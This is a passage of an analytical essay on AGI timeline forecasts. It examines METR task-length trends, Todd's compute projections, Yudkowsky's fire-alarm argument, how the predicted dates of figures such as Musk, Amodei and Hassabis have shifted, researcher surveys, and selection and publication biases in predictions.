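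But the story seems to be wrong. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of Festinger's papers, which archivists had recently opened to researchers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the flood was due, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and its recruiting stopped. The observers had also interfered. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, and the research team had made up psychic messages. Kelly concluded that the book's authors knew its central claims were false.

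Other cases are more varied. In 1960 more than a hundred members of an American Pentecostal group spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 that the members kept their faith when they came out, but didn't try to convert anyone. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many of them left the movement. Others decided the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. We know more about groups that survive, because they leave records and descendants, so cases like these probably make failed prophecies look less damaging than they are.

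AGI forecasters also differ from these groups. Most give probabilities spread over many years, rather than a single day as Martin did, and they can change their dates before those dates arrive. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo wrote that his dates had moved about a year later over the previous year, and that this had been a psychological relief. He doesn't sound like someone whose friends pressured him to keep an early date, though he is also one of the people others defer to. By November 2026, he and others had moved their dates earlier again, which could reflect shared evidence as easily as mutual influence.

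One writer proposed that the community stop and reconsider in 2028 if the world still felt much as it did in mid-2025. He wanted members to commit to this in advance so that a failure would be harder to explain away. Other members objected that 2028 was too soon, since most of their predictions would still be open. By December 2026, AI had already changed so much that his condition was unlikely to be met.

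## The view that early dates report the evidence and social pressure delays them

Many people who predict early dates think the evidence is enough to explain their predictions. AI has improved quickly and measurably for years, and in their view, extending the measurements gives a date a few years away. They are more puzzled that so many experts gave late dates for so long, and they think experts did so partly because late dates sounded more respectable.

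### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a detailed argument of this kind. Each year, companies were training their leading models with over four times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms were making each unit of computing power about three times as effective. What Todd called effective compute was therefore growing roughly twelvefold a year. He calculated that by about 2028 someone could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. He estimated that the increase had been equally large between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

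Companies had also found new ways to improve a model after this first stage of training. In one, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the company trains it to favor the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. By late 2024 o1, an OpenAI model trained this way, scored 70%, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. Companies were also letting models think for longer and giving them tools and memory so they could work as agents.

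Todd pointed out that small gains in reliability can suddenly make an agent useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

Todd expected this growth to continue until at least 2028 and then run into limits. AI chips would be using about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. Training costs would rise from billions of dollars towards trillions, and companies would run short of researchers to hire. Either AI would be doing much of the research by about 2030, or progress would slow. He thought these outcomes about equally likely, though he said his estimate varied from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

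Someone who accepts this argument should think AGI is more likely to arrive in each of the next few years than in a typical year of the late 2030s. The year she considers most likely will then be early, even if she thinks AGI may well take decades. She can reach that conclusion without owning shares in an AI company or being influenced by enthusiastic friends.

### The trend in task length

Todd also relied on METR's measurements of task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon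 of the best models doubled about every seven months, from a few seconds to about an hour. Todd extended the trend and projected a horizon of several weeks by the end of 2028.

The horizon has grown faster since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On new and harder tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with the six hours Todd had roughly extrapolated for the end of 2026.

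If that pace continues, models will complete tasks that take a person a month of full-time work (167 hours) by about September 2027, and tasks that take a year (2,000 hours) by about October 2028. If the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, they won't complete year-long tasks until the summer of 2030, which is still an early date.

An error about the length of task that AGI requires changes the predicted date surprisingly little. If the right length is ten years instead of one, and the length of task AI can do grows tenfold a year, the date moves by only one year. An error about the growth rate matters much more, but the growth rate seems to be measured more reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the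 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The human completion times are a weakness, though. For an earlier set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

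### From test scores to AGI

Some forecasters derive a date directly from the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and said this suggested a median of three years to AGI. But a forecaster also needs a reason to think that a model which completes long software tasks can do nearly all other intellectual work.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The tasks METR uses come mostly from software and related fields, and a computer can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The human times are also for people new to a project, such as contractors, so an experienced employee could do much more in eight hours.

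Todd thought the strongest argument against his own view was that AI might become superhuman at problems with checkable answers, because companies can train models on those most easily, and remain mediocre at deciding what to work on. If a programmer spends half her time writing code and half working out what to build, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, then ten hours of her old work takes five and a half, so she is less than twice as productive.

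METR's newer tests give this argument some support. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. AI may also speed up research before it has good judgement, and it probably already does so at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

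The most direct challenge to this view comes from records of AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But if the figures for real work also double every 3.6 months, they will reach the current benchmark-based estimates in about a year and a half.

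More seriously, Naam claims they aren't doubling that fast. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied, and if that continues, dates based on the trend are far too early. But four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

Even the benchmark trend is less uniform than it looks on a graph. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has a problem like this, because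 none has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer. Exponential growth in task length therefore doesn't show that general ability has grown exponentially.

Forecasters who use this trend also share its errors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. If fifty forecasters say 2028 because they all extended the same line, their agreement provides little more evidence than one forecast.

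### The smoke-filled room

The usual source for the claim that social pressure delays people's dates is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, the Berkeley institute where Taylor worked. The essay begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

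Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke. If each person had been as likely to report it as a participant who was alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups.

Yudkowsky thought each student tried to look calm while watching how the others reacted, and took their calm faces as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Experts would be able to dispute every sign of progress, and anyone who took one seriously would risk embarrassment until AGI existed.

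He also thought that experts who said AGI was decades away were mostly reporting how hard it would be to build with the tools they had. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered, and one named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Researchers reached 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

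People remember Wright's remark because it was so wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such remarks are wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that others had said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away. He argued that an expert would feel equally pessimistic whether the invention was near or distant, so the feeling is poor evidence that AGI is distant. It isn't evidence that AGI is near either. He doubted that anyone could time such an invention more than a year or two ahead, which would rule out a confident prediction of 2030 as well as one of 2060.

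The experiment is also a loose analogy, because the students had only a few minutes and mostly sat in silence, whereas AI researchers have been arguing for years. In *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, Grace (2021) replied that society doesn't need one unmistakable alarm. She argued that people took precautions over the ozone hole and early genetic engineering without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

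Events since then fit Grace's account better. In 2025 von der Leyen told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning within a year, evidently without fear of embarrassment. Such fear may explain many of the late dates people gave in 2017, but it explains late dates given in 2026 less well.

### Why experts might prefer late dates

Failed predictions are embarrassing, and AI is famous for them. After the funding collapse of the late 1980s, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they didn't want to be seen as dreamers. A professor who wrongly predicts AGI by 2028 will hear about it in 2029, but if she predicts 2060 and AGI arrives sooner, people will be talking about AGI rather than her mistake.

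In 2023 a MIRI employee argued, in reply to Sempere, that academics gain from sounding respectable and normal. He thought AI researchers had a further reason to play down the dangers of their own field, and that serious newspapers tended to follow the academics. He was mainly discussing danger, but researchers who want to sound sober about danger will probably want to sound sober about dates too.

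Kokotajlo went further in an online discussion in the early 2020s, saying he thought information cascades were one of the main reasons people's dates, at least in his community, were as late as they were. He had asked readers of one of his posts for two dates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also considered other people's opinions, and the first was noticeably earlier. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet in public, partly because they feared their arguments would help somebody build it.

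A cascade can work this way. In the example of people who say "early" or "late" in turn, if the first two say "late", everyone after them will too. But Kokotajlo himself called his evidence weak. Readers of a post about how soon AGI might come are not a typical group, and those who moved their dates later out of respect for other experts may have been reasoning sensibly from what they knew.

His opponent also worried about cascades, but thought they were making dates too early. The opponent objected to calling 20 years a "long" timeline because that made a radical opinion sound like the consensus. Each could explain the other's view as the product of social pressure, so that explanation didn't show which of them was right. They agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

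Experts have less reason to posture when their reputations aren't at stake. AI Impacts published the answers to its 2023 survey without the researchers' names, and the combined forecast still put high-level machine intelligence more than two decades away. Most of those researchers probably meant what they said, but they, like people who expect AGI in 2028, could have picked up their opinions from colleagues.

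### Planning for an early date without expecting one

In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Isidor Rabi that there was a "remote possibility" of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and explained that he meant 10%. Szilard later recalled that Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. People who work on the dangers of AI often reason like Rabi, and plan for early dates that they think unlikely.

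Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within three years. She can either test the safety of current models or spend several years training students. If AGI arrives within three years, few people will have prepared for it, and her tests will lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, while training students won't help. If it arrives later, the tests will be obsolete, and the students will lower the chance by a tenth of a point, since many others will also be working on the problem.

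The tests lower the risk by 0.15 points on average (15% of 1), and the students lower it by 0.085 (85% of 0.1). So she should run the tests, even though she thinks there is an 85% chance they will be wasted. Someone who sees her working to a three-year deadline may conclude that she expects AGI in three years. A community of such people could seem to be predicting AGI by 2029 even though none of them thinks it likely.

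The answer depends on how much more she can achieve if AGI comes early. If the students would lower the risk by a fifth of a point instead of a tenth, their average effect would be 0.17 points and she should train them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this difference in expected impact "leverage". Its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it describes as rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

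Forethought accepts that if the date is 2027, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger of AI taking over will be greater. But a later date gives people more time to learn and gather resources. Effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year, and nine more years at that rate would make it 2.4 to 7.5 times as large. Forethought estimates that a future in which AI doesn't take over would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a slower transition would make it harder for a few people to seize power. It concludes that researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by planning for the earliest dates, that donors should look somewhat further ahead, and that people trying to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over should plan for dates at least ten years away.

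These estimates are largely guesswork, but they show that an early date doesn't automatically deserve priority. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, arguing that most people should plan for a wide range of dates because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow one. Writing in 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% chance that it would arrive in 3 to 100 years.

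Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for early dates, while people who already work on AI safety may be planning too heavily around them. His example is a book that takes five years to write, publish and have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book kept 80% of its value. The progress of 2026 is a reason to raise that chance. If it is now 1 in 2, the book keeps half its value, and is still worth writing if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as anything quicker.

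## Whether the predicted date keeps moving away

Sceptics often joke that AGI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. If they are right, forecasters who predict AGI in 2028 today will predict it in 2030 when 2028 comes, and there is little point in planning around either year. A receding date is one that moves later as time passes, so that the predicted wait stays about the same. The date predicted by AI forecasters as a group could recede even if no individual ever changed their date, so the claim needs different evidence for the group than for individuals.

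### Twenty years away

The best-known evidence for the joke comes from the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found them while collecting 257 predictions about AI from the literature. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median expert's date if a source reported several experts. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

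Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions, more than a third, had lead times of 16 to 25 years. These included 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). They found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s. One explanation they considered was that predicting twenty years is convenient for researchers, because it makes their work sound relevant and they will probably have retired before anyone can show they were wrong.

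Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Grace (2016) explained with their agreement in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently misread one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups.

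Armstrong then repeated the count with the predictors split into four groups. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everybody else. Half of that last group's predictions were for dates more than 75 years away. So people's dates did vary with their field, although the groups were small.

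This correction doesn't affect the cluster of predictions at around twenty years, because the cluster doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if its lead time was under 17 years. The list of failures therefore had to leave out long lead times.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaner version of the list. The group removed duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added missing predictions, for a total of 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar lead times, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and its lead time was only 0.13. If lead times stay the same over decades, the predicted dates must be moving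 later.

The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with lead times below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI's founders seem to have been unusually optimistic, and later forecasters mostly allowed more time.

These data can't support much more than that. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little opportunity for lead times to change. They also came mostly from different people. If one person said in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and another said in 2010 that it would arrive in 2030, the typical date would move by twenty years even though neither person changed their mind.

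A reader in the LessWrong discussion *How We're Predicting AI* suggested another explanation for the cluster. Many of the predictions were recent, so perhaps experts were starting to agree on a date around 2040, which happened to be about twenty-five years away. One of the study's authors replied that forecasters rarely cited each other. The reader answered that people are often influenced by things they don't cite, and suggested checking in the 2020s whether predictions still clustered around 2040. The heads of the largest AI companies now name dates around 2028, which is neither close to 2040 nor twenty years away.

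### The Maes-Garreau law

Another popular theory is that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data. Kelly did a small search of his own and found only that many people expected such things within their lifetimes.

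Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the year of the forecaster's death. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of that estimate. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it, about nine would have fallen that close. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and lead time (−0.017). If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older forecasters have fewer years left to live.

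The law may still hold for mind uploading, which could directly save someone from dying, but it doesn't explain today's early AGI dates well. Altman will be only 42 in March 2028, when he hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and expects AGI by 2029, fits the law much better, but he is only one person.

### A test for one person's dates

We can check whether someone's predicted date is receding by plotting the dates they predict against when they made the predictions and measuring the slope of the line. A slope of 0 means they have kept the same date. A slope of 1 means the date moves a year later every year, so AGI never gets closer. A slope of 0.5 means it gets closer at half speed, so someone who says it is four years away should expect to wait eight. A negative slope means they now expect AGI earlier than they used to.

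Elon Musk's predictions are a common example of a receding date. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes two of them. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His predicted date moved back two years in about 2.4 years, or 0.83 years per year. If it keeps moving at that rate, the predicted date will arrive in about 2034.

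Musk's two predictions have different targets, although Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, thinks Musk simply made the same prediction again with a later date. The earlier version required an AI smarter than any one person, which could still be bad at some digital tasks. The 2026 version leaves out physical work but requires superhuman ability at everything else. Part of the delay may therefore reflect a more demanding target.

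The slope also depends on which of Musk's statements we include. In 2022 he wrote that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024 he predicted a much earlier date, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. The next month, when asked how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year". By December 2025 he was saying it might come as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

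In March 2026, Elon Musk agreed with a social media post predicting that AI would surpass humanity in about three years (Gizchina, *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years*, 2026). That September, he reportedly said that AI would be better than people in every field by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest (Jin, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, 2026).

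A straight line fitted to Musk's six statements since April 2024 has a slope of about 1, but adding his 2022 statement brings the slope close to 0. Some of the statements also aren't central estimates. "As soon as 2026" is only the earliest date he thought possible. Two months before saying it, he had given his company's next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of being the first AGI, according to Sherwood News (2026). Musk's date has probably receded since 2024, but his public statements are too inconsistent to show how fast.

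### Founders and forecasters compared

Kurzweil has hardly moved his date. He named 2029 in 1999, and in June 2024 he told Marcus (2024) that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction of AI that could do any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets might take longer. His other version of the prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test, may be easier to meet. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time.

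Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, has also kept his date. In October 2023 he repeated his 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). AIgazine traces the estimate back to 2009, when he thought 2025 was the most likely year and his average estimate was about 2028.

He now distinguishes two kinds of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He gives a 50% chance by 2028 to minimal AGI, which could do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would take another three to six years. His slope is 0 if he originally meant minimal AGI and between 0.2 and 0.4 if he meant full AGI, still far below the slope of 1 for a date that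 moves back a year every year.

Amodei's dates have moved later. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years AI might seem like a well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away. Using the middle of each range, his predicted date moved about 0.6 years later for each year that passed. This figure probably makes his date look less stable than it was, because his target had become far harder, from an hour of educated conversation to being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

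Hassabis's date has moved the other way, from 2030 in June 2025 to about the spring of 2029 in October 2026, a slope of roughly −0.9. 澎湃新闻 reported that he told the *Wall Street Journal* he kept moving his expected date closer. He has often said that he and his co-founders thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project when they started it in 2010. If he remembers correctly, his date has barely changed in sixteen years, and the movements that look large within 2026 are small over that span.

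| Person | Earlier prediction | Later prediction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024: end of 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 0.8 |
| Amodei | August 2023: two to three years | January 2026: one to two years | 0.6 |
| Kurzweil | 1999: 2029 | June 2024: 2029 | 0 |
| Legg | 2011: 50% by 2028 | October 2023: 50% by 2028 | 0 |
| Hassabis | June 2025: 2030 | October 2026: two to three years | −0.9 |

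The table omits Altman because his dates are for two different milestones, superintelligence and an automated AI researcher. But he too seems to have become more optimistic. Marcus quotes an interview published in September 2026 in which Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen".

His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, telling reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether the new model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Forecasters whose dates are about to pass can move them or accept a weaker definition of AGI. The slope test detects only changed dates, so it should always come with a comparison of definitions.

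If Belsunces Gonçalves is right that promoters keep AGI at a distance where nobody can check their promises, the slopes should be near 1. Only Musk's is close, and only if we start counting in 2024. Independent forecasters have also changed their predictions, sometimes a great deal. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 by early 2020, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. This comparison includes only people whom journalists still quote, so it would miss someone who predicted AGI by 1985 and then lost interest in the subject.

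### What researchers expect

Surveys of researchers don't support the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Participants surveyed at AI@50, a 2006 conference, gave a median of 2056, according to AI Impacts. Ten years later, the first survey by Grace and colleagues put machines that could do every task better than people at 2061. Their 2022 survey gave 2060, and their 2023 survey gave 2047. The lead time fell from 50 years in 2006 to 24 in 2023, though the surveys had different respondents.

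Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period. Grace and colleagues also recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two, but found that this made little difference. The wording of the questions can't account for the change either, because even the half of respondents whose version tends to produce later dates put the milestone 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years the whole group gave in 2022.

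The same researchers changed their minds much less about specific tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them the dates moved later. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their estimates of what it would soon be able to do.

The answers for full automation of labor are harder to interpret. In 2016 researchers expected it around 2136. By 2022 their date was 2164, so it had moved back about 28 years in six years. A year later it was 2116. Because the date moved by decades in both directions, the researchers probably had very weak opinions about it rather than a settled belief that was slowly changing.

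The joke probably comes partly from people hearing public predictions more often than survey results. AI Impacts compared the two and found that surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. One likely reason is that people who expect AGI soon are more inclined to say so publicly, because their prediction is more exciting.

### How an honest date can recede

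A predicted date can recede even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI depends on an idea that somebody might have at any time, and gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so her median is twenty years away. If ten years pass without AGI and she learns nothing new, the yearly chance is still 3.4% and her median is still twenty years away. Her predicted date has moved ten years later in ten years, which is a slope of exactly 1.

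A predicted date can keep moving away even when each prediction is correct. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has a 50% chance of decaying in the next twenty years, however long it has already lasted. A physicist who gives that estimate in 1990, and again in 2010 because the atom still hasn't decayed, is right both times.

A researcher who isn't sure how hard AGI is should move her date even faster. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to have a 20% or a 2% chance of arriving each year. Her median is then about eight years away. If ten years pass without AGI, she should give the 20% rate only a 12% chance of being right, because at that rate AGI would probably have arrived by then. Her median should now be 28 years away. Over those ten years, correct reasoning has moved her predicted date thirty years later.

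This defence works less well for people who get their dates from measured trends. If someone expects AGI in 2029 because the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling, and it doubles on schedule, their date should stay at 2029. If the date still moves back by a year every year, then either the trend has slowed or they have changed their mind about what AGI requires. Amodei relies on such trends, so he can't explain his later dates just by saying that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. The change in his definition explains them better.

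### When missed dates become evidence

Even a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year should not expect to keep missing. Her median is the date by which she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose she names a new median only after the last one has passed. If her probabilities are right, she will miss the first date half the time, the first two a quarter of the time, and all of the first five once in 32 times. After five misses, she is much more likely to have been too optimistic than unlucky.

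This applies only if the periods don't overlap. A founder who says "two years" every month for two years has made 24 predictions, but they all fail for nearly the same reason and should count as little more than one miss. The same is true when many people predict AGI within the same period. Most of the 15 failed predictions in the 2012 study failed because nobody built AGI in the twentieth century, so they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence.

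The history of the whole field is weaker evidence against AGI forecasts than it seems. Three twenty-year periods have passed since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, and the fourth will end in 2036. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each of the first three, there was a 1 in 8 chance that it would arrive in none of them, the same as the chance of tossing three heads in a row. Simon and Minsky look worse because they were far more confident in their early forecasts. If two forecasts each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 in 100.

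Musk has clearly missed only one AGI date so far, the end of 2025. If he meant it as a median, missing it is no more surprising than losing a coin toss. His record looks worse with his other predictions included. Self-driving Teslas were delayed, and Fortune noted in 2024 that his first flight to Mars had slipped from 2024 to 2029 and that the Cybertruck had come out more than two years late. These predictions have little to do with AI research, but they are a good reason to expect his dates to be too early.

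Critics can also find long runs of failed predictions by searching for them. If a hundred people each made five separate predictions, and each prediction really had a 50% chance of coming true, about three people would still miss all five. Listing only those three would make the whole group look foolish. Marcus didn't choose his target this way in April 2024, when he offered to bet Musk $1 million that the new prediction would fail. An investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million (Marcus, 2024, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk didn't reply, but Marcus would have won the bet.

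## Whether people with something to gain predict earlier dates

If money or loyalty leads people to predict AGI sooner, people who build AI should give earlier dates than people who only study it, and heads of companies should give the earliest dates of all. At first sight they do. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman have named dates between 2027 and 2029 for AGI or something like it, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047, about two decades later.

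Grace and colleagues also list forecasts from people outside the companies. Few of these people had AI shares to sell, yet they expected AGI sooner than the researchers did. The median on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Sempere belongs to, gave 2043. Lifland and colleagues, who don't work for an AI company either, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

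The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. Respondents predicted when most of a panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median prediction was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

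Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is later, roughly 2057 if we interpolate between the experts' answers. Definitions also vary between these forecasts, so a difference of three or four years between groups means little, though a difference of two decades needs explaining.

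### Why optimists may be overrepresented

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found a gap of the same size in older predictions, using the cleaned-up list of public predictions that began with the 2012 study. The median person working on AGI was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher working on something else. AI researchers seemed more optimistic than people outside the field, and futurists were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers, although those groups were small.

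AI Impacts thinks AGI researchers predict earlier dates partly because people choose fields they expect to succeed. Suppose 1,000 students know the same facts about AI. Half expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60, so their average is 40. If 30% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists become AGI researchers, the field will have 150 optimists and 50 pessimists, with an average of 30 years. The 800 students who do something else will average 42.5. Career choice alone would create this 12.5-year gap, even if no one learned anything new, earned a salary or changed their mind.

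In this example, the researchers' average moved ten years from the original 40, and the other students' average moved only two and a half. AI Impacts makes the same point about the real groups, arguing that when a small group splits off from a large one, most of the distortion should be in the small group.

This matters because small groups make most of the public predictions. Of the 41 statements on the list made since 2000, AGI researchers made 13, other AI researchers 16, futurists six, and everybody else six. Most surveys also went to people in the field. AI Impacts concluded that public predictions were probably too early, by something like decades.

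That conclusion now looks doubtful. AI Impacts acknowledged that the AGI researchers might have known more, and progress since then suggests that they were closer to the truth than their colleagues. People may also choose a field because they correctly expect it to succeed soon.

### Why early dates get published

Even if every group held the same opinions, early predictions would be easier to find than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to publish opinions they think others don't share. Someone who expects AGI in ten years is also more worried or excited about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, which makes them more likely to write a book.

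People who collect predictions can add to the problem by leaving out those who expect AI later or never. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. One list of predictions recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil that a computer would pass, but recorded no prediction by Kapor. The list also included several predictions of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. It included only those who chose the first answer.

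Even a careful collection of predictions can contain too many early dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. If each date falls in the middle of its decade, the predictions in the books will average 2025, while all ten writers' expectations average 2050.

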